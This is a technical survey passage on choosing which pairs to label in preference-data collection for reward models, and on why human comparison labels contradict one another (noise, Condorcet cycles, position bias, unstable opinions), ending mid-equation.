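In the chain, nine resistors of 0.1 ohms separate the two end items, so the resistance between them is 0.9 ohms. In the star, two such resistors separate any two outer items, so the resistance is 0.2 ohms. When all pairs are compared, each pair's own labels form a resistor of 0.5 ohms, in parallel with eight two-step routes of 1 ohm each. The reciprocals sum to $2 + 8 = 10$, so the resistance between any two items is 0.1 ohms.

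Dividing the 90 labels equally among all pairs gives the lowest average variance. The average variance is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda$ over the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues $\lambda$, and the eigenvalues sum to twice the number of labels. With that total fixed, the sum of reciprocals is smallest when the non-zero eigenvalues are all equal, which happens only if every pair has the same number of labels.

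The choice of pairs matters more as the number of items grows. With 100 items and any fixed number of labels, the chain's average variance is 34 times that of comparing all pairs, and the ring's is 17 times. The star's is less than twice that of all pairs, however many items there are.

Even the best choice of pairs can't make up for too few votes. One vote between two evenly matched responses has a variance of about 4 on the log-odds scale. With 90 votes on ten such responses, the standard error of a score difference is about $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$ if the votes are spread across all pairs, and 1.21 if they only compare neighbors in a chain. An error of 0.63 turns even odds into almost 2 to 1.

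### Room for contradictions

The star and the ring are about equally precise, but only the ring can reveal preferences that form a cycle. The star is a spanning tree, so its comparisons never form a cycle, however many labels each pair gets. Repeated labels can still show that people disagree about a pair.

With only one cycle, we can tell that something is wrong but not where. Suppose all the labels on one pair are off by 1. In the ring, least squares leaves an error of 0.1 on each of the ten pairs. When all pairs are compared, it leaves 0.8 on the faulty pair and at most 0.1 on any other.

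### Bounds for votes

When the labels are votes, the resistance also depends on the scores. By the variance formula given earlier, each vote acts like a resistor of 4 ohms in an even match and 101 ohms in a 99–1 match. A star is therefore a poor design if its central item is far better or worse than the rest. If the centre wins 99% of its votes against each other item, every variance is about 25 times as large as with an evenly matched centre. Preference datasets that compare one expert-written response with several rejected ones could easily have this problem.

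*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives minimax bounds, which describe the error of the best possible method on the worst possible set of true scores. The paper assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, the graph is connected, the true scores lie within a known range, and the curve relating score gap to win rate is known. For $n$ items and $N$ labels, the total squared error of the scores can't shrink faster than $n^2/N$, up to a constant. Maximum likelihood achieves that rate if the graph's second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue is large enough. This eigenvalue is small when only a few labels connect two large groups of items.

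| Graph | Total squared error in the worst case, up to constants |
|---|---|
| All pairs, star, two groups with every cross-group pair, expander | $n^2/N$ |
| Hypercube | between $n^2/N$ and $n^2 \log n/N$ |
| Square grid | between $n^2/N$ and $n^3/N$ |
| Chain, ring, two complete halves with one link | between $n^3/N$ and $n^4/N$ |

An expander is a comparison graph in which each item is compared with only a few others, but every group of items has many comparisons with items outside it. The paper recommends expanders for small labeling budgets, because covering all pairs of $n$ items takes at least $n(n-1)/2$ labels.

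The errors are given as ranges because the upper and lower bounds don't quite match. The paper proves that the error is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda$ for labels that record a margin, and conjectures that the same is true for votes. If the conjecture is right, the chain, the ring and the linked halves all have errors of order $n^3/N$.

The linked halves show that having many pairs isn't enough. Two complete groups of five items, joined by one link, use 21 pairs and have 12 independent cycles. Yet spreading 90 labels evenly over those pairs gives an average variance of 0.25, worse than the star's, because the link gets only about four labels. Giving the link 30 labels and every other pair three lowers the average to 0.20.

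The paper also tested the ranking of designs in three experiments, in which crowdworkers compared circles by area, photographed people by age, or pairs of American cities by distance. Each experiment had 140 workers, assigned at random to five designs. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, as predicted. These questions all have true answers, though, and the paper warns that the ranking could change if the model fits the data badly. The model may well fit preferences between AI responses badly.

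Hendrickx and colleagues bound the error using effective resistance instead of eigenvalues. As before, they assume Bradley-Terry votes, with the same large number $k$ on every compared pair. If the weights differ by a factor of at most $b$, the squared relative error of log least squares is at most about $b^2 R_{\max}/k$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest resistance between two items when each compared pair is a unit resistor. For any method, the relative error in the worst case is at least of order $\sqrt{R_{\mathrm{avg}}/k}$, where $R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average resistance. For a chain of $n$ items, their bound on the relative error grows like $\sqrt n$, while an earlier eigenvalue bound grew like $n^2$. Their rates don't compare designs with the same total number of votes, because they fix the number of votes per pair instead.

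### When only similar items meet

Sometimes people can compare only items that are close together in some sense. Chen models this by placing the items on a line and comparing each one with those up to $r$ places away. The chain is the case $r=1$. Widening the range lowers the circuit's resistance faster than one might expect. If the voltage falls by $g$ per place, a label that spans $d$ places carries a current of $gd$, and $d$ such labels cross any given point on the line. The total current is $g(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + r^2)$, so each place adds a resistance of about $3/r^3$.

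With 100 items and one label per pair, the resistance between the two ends of the chain is 99. Comparing each item with those up to $r = 10$ places away uses 945 of the 4,950 pairs. The line then contributes about 0.26, and getting the current into and out of the two end items adds a term of order $1/r$. In general, the line contributes a resistance of order $n/r^3$, so once $r$ reaches about $\sqrt n$, it adds no more than the ends do. The gap between distant items is then nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between neighbours. On a two-dimensional grid, a range of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough.

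Chen's result is for Bradley-Terry data fitted by maximum likelihood. Only the pairs that people compare need to have moderate odds, so scores can range widely along the line. This suits responses that run from terrible to excellent, provided their rough order is already known. However, for 100 items with $r=10$, the proof requires at least 46 votes on each compared pair before counting constants, or over 43,000 in total. Chen attributes this requirement to loose steps in the proof, and shows that a different method, which scores overlapping groups and then joins them, achieves similar accuracy with far fewer votes.

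### Ready-made designs from decision analysis

Decision analysts usually have one patient person comparing up to 20 items. For this case, Bozóki, Szádoczki and Tekile (2020), in *Filling in pattern designs for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, list graphs showing which pairs to compare. Each item is compared with the same number of others, so no single item is critical (with an odd number of items, one may have an extra comparison). Among such graphs, they look for those with the smallest diameter, which is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two items farthest apart. They did this partly because, in a ranking of table tennis players, a long path between two players seemed to give a misleading result.

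| Items | Opponents per item | Pairs used | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9 of 15 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 of 28 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 of 45 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 30 of 105 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 30 of 190 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 of 190 | 2 |

Good designs can be rare. Of the 805,491 connected graphs that give each of 15 items four opponents, only one has a diameter of 2.

Diameter is a crude criterion because it counts only the shortest route between two items. A star has a diameter of 2, the same as the ten-item design. Effective resistance gives an independent check, and the ten-item design does well on it. This design, called the Petersen graph, has six independent cycles, and any two items that aren't compared directly share exactly one opponent. With 90 labels, six per pair, the average variance is 0.12 and the largest is 0.13. Both are close to the minimum of 0.10, even though the design uses only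 a third of the pairs.

Its drawback is that the shortest of those cycles has five items. Without triangles, we can't count circular triads or find the worst triad, and the HodgeRank decomposition would put all the inconsistency in the harmonic part. For six items, Bozóki and colleagues prefer two triangles joined by three links to a design that compares every item in one group of three with every item in the other, because the second design never compares items within a group directly. The second design is slightly more precise, with an average resistance of 0.60 against 0.63, but the first has triangles, which seems worth the small loss of precision.

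None of this is needed for a typical prompt, which has three or four responses. Four responses make only six pairs, so people can compare them all.

### Repeat a pair or add a new one?

Suppose ten items form a ring with one label on each neighboring pair, and there is money for one more label. Repeating an existing pair lowers the average variance by 5%. Labeling two opposite items lowers it by 19%, because the new label shortens the paths between many pairs of items.

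The case for comparing new pairs is even stronger if individual pairs have quirks. For example, people may favour one response more than the two scores would predict because it corrects an error in the other. More votes on that pair measure the quirk more precisely but don't average it out. Suppose the quirks have half the variance of a single label. With 90 labels on ten items, the average variance is then 0.20 for all pairs and 1.08 for the star, which is 5.4 times as large, compared with 1.8 times without quirks.

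Log least squares needs repeated votes on each pair, because the estimated log-odds are infinite when all the votes agree. If two responses are equally good, this happens half the time with two votes, about 3% of the time with six, and 0.2% of the time with ten. Chen points out that least squares fails for this reason when votes are sparse, in practice as well as in theory. The usual lack-of-fit test also needs several votes per pair.

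For binary labels, it therefore seems best to spread most of the budget over many pairs, fit Bradley-Terry with a weak prior, and repeat a random sample of pairs to estimate how often people disagree. There is less reason to repeat pairs when one person is making careful ratio judgements.

### Choosing the next pair as labels come in

The designs so far fix the pairs before anyone answers. Xu and colleagues choose them one at a time, in two ways.

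Their first method chooses pairs using only the graph. At each step it computes the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This vector assigns a number to each item, and items in parts of the graph that are weakly linked to each other get very different numbers. The method picks the pair whose numbers differ most, asks a person to compare them, adds the comparison to the Laplacian and repeats. The answers don't affect which pairs it picks, so one could list all the pairs beforehand.

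The second method also uses the answers. It starts from a normal prior on the scores and looks for the pair whose next label should change the current beliefs most. Let $d$ be the current estimate of the pair's score difference and $C$ its variance, which is essentially the effective resistance between the two items. A label $y$, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, then brings an information gain (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old beliefs) of

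$$\frac12\left[\frac{C\,(y-d)^2}{(1+C)^2} + \log(1+C) - \frac{C}{1+C}\right],$$

with the noise variance set to 1. The method averages this over the two possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and picks the pair with the largest average. It then asks a randomly chosen person and updates the scores.

The gain is larger for pairs with high resistance and for pairs whose items look close. If the chance of $+1$ is $(1+d)/2$, as in Xu and colleagues' simulation, a pair with $C=0.5$ has an expected gain of 0.147 when the two items are tied and 0.076 when $d = 0.8$. In their simulations, near-ties also got more labels than clear cases.

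In a simulation with 16 items and 30–35% of the labels wrong, both methods recovered the true order about equally well, and better than random pairs did. Most of this benefit seems to come from building a well-connected graph, which doesn't require looking at the labels.

Both methods also beat random pairs in replays of two existing human datasets, one with 38,400 comparisons of videos by 209 people and the other with 43,266 comparisons of images by 328 people. On the videos, the method that used the answers was slightly better than the other. That method also clearly beat random pairs on 491 documents that people had compared by reading difficulty. The video test took the ranking from the full dataset as the truth, so it measures how quickly a method approaches that ranking, not whether the ranking is right.

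Each new label changes the Laplacian only slightly, so the second method can run quickly by updating its matrix inverse instead of recomputing it. For 32 items and 496 labels, this cut the running time from 1,718 seconds to half a second.

### How adaptive pairing can mislead

Xu and colleagues warn that the second method is sensitive to outliers, and that the first sometimes works better when early labels are bad. An early mistake affects both the scores and the choice of later pairs. If a good response loses its first few votes by chance, the method may score it far below responses of similar quality, treat its comparisons with them as settled, and select other pairs instead. Correcting the mistake then takes longer than it would with random pairs.

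Dropping responses after early losses biases their scores downward, even when every vote is fair. Suppose each new response is compared with an equally good reference response. The developer drops it if it loses the first vote and collects a second vote if it wins. Half of the responses finish with a win rate of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%. The average is 37.5%, although every response has a true win rate of 50%. Pooling all the votes gives 50%, because responses that won their first vote contribute two votes each, but it doesn't correct the scores of individual responses.

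Raw win rates also lose their meaning, because a method that pairs items of similar strength pushes every item's win rate towards 50%. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of the items each one is compared with, but only to the extent that its assumptions hold. If preferences form a cycle, the choice of pairs can change the ranking, as a later section explains.

A simple safeguard is to keep part of the labeling budget, perhaps a fifth, for pairs drawn at random. Developers can then check whether scores fitted to the adaptively chosen pairs predict the labels on the random pairs.

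### Informative pairs for a reward model

When every response has its own score, a vote gives the most information about the gap between two scores when they are close. A reward model instead learns weights shared across responses, and a vote on a very close pair gives almost no information about those weights. In a model with a single feature whose weight is 1, the information one vote gives about the weight is $p(1-p)x^2$, where $x$ is the difference in that feature between the two responses and $p$ is the logistic function of $x$. This is zero when the responses have the same feature value and largest at $x \approx 2.4$, where the better response should win about 92% of the votes.

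This fits Sun and colleagues' finding, in the simulations described earlier, that training on the two middle-scoring responses to each prompt often failed. The advice to favour near-ties therefore applies to scoring a fixed set of items and needs testing before it is applied to reward-model data.

### Responses that share an opening

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, change how the responses are generated as well as which ones people compare. They call their data tree-structured, meaning a tree of text, which is unrelated to spanning trees. A language model writes a full response to the prompt, and a program cuts it into segments. The program then goes back to an earlier cut, keeps the text up to that point, and has the model write a new ending. It repeats this until every branching point has the planned number of continuations. Each path from the prompt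 to the end of a branch is one complete response. People compare random pairs of these responses, so the two responses in many pairs share an opening. In their "chain-based" baseline, the model writes every response independently.

Their theory treats all possible responses as nodes of one large graph. Labels link some responses. Others are linked because a pretrained language model already treats them as similar, so learning the reward of one gives information about the other. The uncertainty about two responses is the variance that accumulates along a path between them. This resembles effective resistance, except that the links come from the language model as well as from people.

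They derive how the average uncertainty shrinks as the number of labels $D$ grows. Shared openings help when the task is very diverse and the links between similar responses are noisy, which they interpret as having few labels. The advantage is then a factor of

$$\frac{(\log D)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log D},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly responses become easier to relate as one divides them into smaller groups. When the links are nearly noiseless, independent responses win by a factor of $(\log D)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. For less diverse tasks, the two designs have the same rate.

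These factors are modest at realistic sizes. With 20,000 labels and $\alpha = 0.5$, the advantage is a factor of 1.4 in the first case and the disadvantage is a factor of 2.5 in the second. With the same number of labels and $\alpha$ above about 0.64, the first factor is below 1, so the advantage would appear only with more data. These figures ignore unknown constants. They also compare upper bounds on the uncertainty, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower uncertainty. The theory is therefore a reason to try the design, but we can't use it to predict whether the design will help on a given dataset.

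Qiu and colleagues tested it on conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 labelled pairs per task for each design. They trained a reward model on each set, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and compared the resulting models' answers to new prompts.

| Task | Win rate of shared openings over independent responses |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% |
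| School mathematics | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% |
| Average | 65% |

In a separate test on conversation, the reward model picked the best of 4 to 512 responses for further training. Results kept improving with more candidates when the reward model was trained on responses with shared openings, but hardly changed when it was trained on independent responses.

The design may also save reading time. If annotators skip the shared opening, the average length they have to read falls by 21%. The saving comes almost entirely from conversation and mathematics and is negligible for the summaries.

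The main weakness of the tests is that GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the final answers. A 65% win rate therefore shows that the trained model's answers better match GPT-4's preferences, but they may not better match people's. Qiu and colleagues say that a comparison against ground-truth labels led to the same conclusion, which eases this concern for tasks that have right answers, but less so for conversation.

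The labelling also differed between the designs, because GPT-4 compared independent responses in full but, for responses with a shared opening, received the opening as context and compared only what followed. Some of the gain may come from this narrower comparison rather than from the shared opening itself. To separate the two effects, researchers could have people label the same shared-opening pairs twice, once as complete responses and once with the opening set apart, and train a reward model on each set of labels.

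## Why do human labels contradict one another?

Well-chosen pairs can reveal a cycle, but the same cycle can have very different causes. People may make mistakes, judge different pairs by different qualities, or answer without having an opinion. Pooling labels from several people can also create a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. A developer can often tell these cases apart by asking people to label some pairs again.

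| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Slips and near ties | People change their answers on repeats, mostly on close pairs and in no particular direction |
| One person weighing several qualities | The same person gives the same cycle again |
| Different people with different orders | Each person's labels fit an order, and only the pooled labels form a cycle |
| Order of presentation, or wording | Answers shift in one direction when the order or wording changes |
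| No opinion | Repeated answers agree about as often as chance, even on pairs that aren't close |

### Slips and near ties

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people preferred the same response again in 68% of repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". This fits the expectation that close pairs get the noisiest labels, but with only 75 comparisons the gap could be chance. The remaining 32% includes switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

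Even so, 68% leaves room for many accidental cycles. Someone who picks the same response 80% of the time will agree with themselves in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of repeats. Suppose this person really ranks three responses A, B, C and gives the answer that fits this order 80% of the time on each pair. The chance that their three labels form a cycle is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16 .$$

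Tossing coins would give 25%. A person with a coherent order can therefore look intransitive on one triple in six.

Near ties explain much of the disagreement between people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas. Two people gave the same answer only 44% of the time (with an interval of 30% to 58%), but they preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person preferred an idea and the other called it a tie.

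### Can one person's preferences form a cycle?

The best-known evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences*, by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969). The first of his five gambles offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance as the shaded part of a disc, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and the better chance when comparing the first and last, where the difference in chance was obvious. Someone who does both prefers each gamble to the next, but also prefers the last to the first.

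Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and showed each all ten pairs 20 times. Most of the eight produced the predicted cycle. Tversky was looking for people and gambles that would show the effect, so the experiment provides little evidence of how common such cycles are.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies. Tversky had looked at which gamble each person chose most often from each pair. They pointed out that these majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a coherent order at every moment, as long as the order changes from time to time.

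Regenwetter and colleagues' alternative test is based on the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Any coherent order agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so if a person always answers from some coherent order, the shares of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 2. After allowing for sampling error, they found that the data from many of the studies were compatible with transitive preferences.

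The test is lenient, though, because someone with a real cycle who follows it on 65% of trials produces shares that add up to 1.95, and passes. Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, also objected that the test treats a person's repeated choices as independent, although people may remember their earlier answers. So a lasting cycle in one person's preferences is possible, but the case that such cycles are common looks weak.

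In the running example, the shares are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 2.2. If the same ten people voted on every pair and each had a consistent ranking, at most 20 of their 30 votes could follow the cycle. There are 22, so at least two people must have contradicted themselves. That conclusion doesn't follow if different people voted on each pair. Exactly two-thirds of a population can agree with each majority without anyone contradicting themselves, and such a population would produce 22 or more votes that follow the cycle 29% of the time.

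### Three coherent people can make a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank the responses as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority labels can contradict one another even when each annotator is consistent. For example, if annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, the 2–1 majorities form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

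One person's preferences can form a cycle in the same way as the three annotators' if that person judges responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity and prefers whichever response wins on two of the three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, states that human preferences form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons, but it doesn't measure this. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) measured the effect with benchmark metrics instead of a person's criteria. It treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models, and found that cycles were widespread. Several criteria can therefore easily produce a cycle, but people may not weigh criteria by majority vote.

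### How likely are Condorcet cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that Condorcet cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently from the same distribution.

In the simplest version, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can have $6^3 = 216$ combinations of rankings. The three rankings in the table above produce a cycle and can be assigned to the annotators in six ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%. For a very large group, it rises to about 8.8%. Liu, Long and colleagues also simulated every possible way of dividing a population among the six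 rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases.

More responses provide more chances for a cycle. Thirty responses contain ten separate triples, and under impartial culture the rankings within separate triples are independent. With three annotators, the chance that at least one of the ten triples forms a cycle is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{10} \approx 44\% .$$

With 300 responses it is 99.7%. Both figures are underestimates because they leave out overlapping triples. The theorem for impartial culture has the same form. For $n$ responses and three or more annotators, the chance of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

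Impartial culture implies that every response is equally popular, an assumption Liu, Long and colleagues call strong and often unrealistic. They therefore also prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which some responses can be more popular than others. Each annotator picks a favourite, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds.

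The Luce model is more realistic, but it changes what the theorem means. Under this model, an annotator ranks A above B with probability $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The majorities of the whole population therefore follow the weights and can't form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel. With three annotators and three responses weighted 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle is 2.5%, and it approaches zero as the panel grows. The Luce result therefore shows that a fixed panel's majorities will form a cycle if the panel ranks enough responses, not that the population's preferences are cyclic.

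Cycles are also less likely when there are fewer responses to rank, and Liu, Long and colleagues note that annotators usually rank only a few. With four responses and three annotators, the chance of a cycle is at most 22% even under impartial culture, because four responses form four triples, each with a 5.6% chance of a cycle.

Neither model covers the case that seems most worrying, in which people split into groups with different priorities. If a third of users want accuracy above all, a third want clarity and a third want brevity, their rankings could resemble the three-annotator table no matter how many people a developer asks. The theorems can't show how often this happens with AI responses, so it has to be measured.

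### Telling camps from coin-tossing

Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. If each person gives only one label, the two cases look the same in the data. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise labels alone can't identify types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. A developer who wants to find these groups therefore needs several related judgements from each person.

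Asking people the same question twice also helps distinguish different standards from random answers, because people with different standards should agree with themselves more than with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports this pattern in ratings of how similar two responses are. Agreement between people on overall similarity was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). When people rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every answer was within one point of their first on a five-point scale. This suggests that they applied different standards rather than answering at random, although one point is a generous margin and the ratings measured similarity, not preference.

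Pooling repeated answers can also make language models look inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in their choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, and recovers those rankings by fitting a model to the pooled answers.

### Order of presentation

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment on position bias by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

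Position bias can produce a cycle even when people have no preference among the responses. Suppose three responses are equally good, and 60% of people choose whichever is on the left. If the interface always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, most people will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Collecting more votes makes this cycle look more certain. Randomizing which response appears on the left removes the cycle from the expected votes, but the bias still adds noise to individual labels.

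Labels for the same pair can contradict one another if the order of the options affects which one people choose. Showing the pair in both orders tests for this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey respondents may favour either the first or the last option, depending on the task, so the same correction can't be used for every task.

### Wording, and answers without an opinion

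People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In his 1964 research on political surveys, Philip Converse found that the same people gave nearly random answers to some questions when interviewers asked again months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on this research in *Position* to argue that people label some AI responses in a similar way. They looked for evidence in two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful a prompt was.

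These are ratings of identical or similar prompts, not comparisons between responses, so they can show that people's answers are unstable but not that their preferences form a cycle.

Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, using a language model's numerical summaries of the prompts to measure similarity. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

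| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM rate is hard to interpret because an appendix gives a very different rate, 54.9% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs), at the same similarity threshold. Both datasets' rates also include differences that people may have had good reason for. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involve the same response to the same prompt. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differ in meaning, so one prompt in each should get a higher harm rating than the other.

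The more convincing PRISM cases are the 44 in which the prompt, response and language model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model was rated 87 and 54. That answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four of the remaining five cases to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

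This classification relies on the researchers' reading of the content. A person might also rate a greeting 10 and then 100 because they were careless or were rating the whole conversation. The 44 cases include only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, so they don't show what share of all repeated ratings change.

People sometimes rate the same request differently when its wording changes. In the three PluriHarms pairs whose prompts ask for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average changed by only 1.1 because the individual shifts cancelled out. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, the average changed by 14.9 points. Asking more people would average out individual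 shifts that cancel, but a shift in the average would remain.

### The 18.6% of harm labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the group's judgment. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so that people who use the whole scale wouldn't automatically count as inconsistent.

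One study simulated a small labelling team by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". It reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with above-median inconsistency also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, so removing them makes the verdicts stricter.

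The direction of the effect matters more than its exact size, which is doubtful. The appendix reports 17 changed prompts when only consistent annotators vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do. Together these make 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators would change only 17 prompts, or about 11%. The 13.2-point shift in mean ratings that the abstract reports as the effect of filtering is the gap between the two halves of the annotators, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

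The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful annotator should rate them differently. Someone who rates nearly everything about child harm at 100 would count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes a safety question from a request for instructions. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. That link is a good reason to check which annotators are being filtered out, but it doesn't show that the stricter ratings are correct.

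### People often don't notice when someone swaps their choice

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. In four trials per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant praised a swapped response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

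Failing to report a swap doesn't mean that the original choice was arbitrary. The page showed only one response, without its A or B label, so participants had to recognise the text from memory, and some may have trusted the page over their own recollection. Some also described the swaps in the final questionnaire although they had reported none earlier. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is better evidence of unstable or differing preferences. The dataset's creators had agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time.

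### Has anyone counted the cycles?

Agreement and repeat rates don't show how often people's comparisons form cycles. A search for measurements of this in human comparisons of AI responses from 2025 and 2026 found none. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured it for language model judges and found that 10.8% of the cases it examined for Llama 3 8B were intransitive.

Most preference datasets can't show how often a person's preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A suitable study would have each person compare all three pairs among three responses, mixed in with other questions, and repeat the task some days later to distinguish lasting cycles from one-off mistakes.

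### Why the cause matters

More labels remove cycles that come from noise but confirm cycles in the group's preferences. To see this, compare two populations. In the first, everyone ranks the responses A, B, C but gives the answer that fits this order only 80% of the time. In the second, people answer without mistakes, but they divide equally among the three orders in the Condorcet example. If every label comes from a different random person, the chance that the majorities form a cycle is:

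| Labels per pair | One order, with slips | Three orders, no slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 33% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 11 | 1% | 68% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 99.9% |

Near ties take far more labels to resolve than clear preferences do. If 51% of people prefer A to B, a majority of 1,001 randomly chosen people will still favour B about 26% of the time. Accepting the tie may then be more sensible than paying for more labels.

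Labels given without a preference, by contrast, shrink the score gap. Suppose 80% of people with a preference favour A over B, but half of all labels are coin tosses. A's expected share of the votes is then 65%, and its log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0.619. Collecting more labels will establish that A is ahead, but the score gap will stay less than half as large as it should be.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. One of the reward models changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the largest score gaps, and on 40% when they were on the pairs with the smallest gaps. Reversing every close pair is harsher than ordinary noise, which would leave about half of those labels correct by chance, but a shared bias on close pairs could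 do similar damage.

To check for these problems, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 5%, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. However, repeats can't detect that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every repeat test and still disagree, and someone would have to ask them what they meant to find out why.

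## What do scores mean when no consistent ordering exists?

If a cycle comes from people's real preferences, no set of scores can reproduce it. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that scores can match the direction of every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The scoring methods still return a number for each response, because they compute the scores that fit the labels best.

In the Condorcet cycle with three annotators, each response beats the next by 2–1. When every pair has the same number of votes, the row geometric mean, the eigenvector method, the spanning-tree average and Bradley-Terry all give the three responses the same score. Bradley-Terry then predicts 50% on every pair, although no pair is tied.

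When a cycle is lopsided, one response scores higher than the others. In the running example, A scores highest because it wins 60% of its votes overall, even though C beats it 6–4. A language model trained to fully maximize this reward would always give A.

### Extra votes on one pair can reverse the ranking

Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the share of all votes that fall on that pair. As votes accumulate, the Bradley-Terry scores approach those that minimise

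$$-\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,\big[P_{ij}\log p_{ij} + P_{ji}\log p_{ji}\big] ,$$

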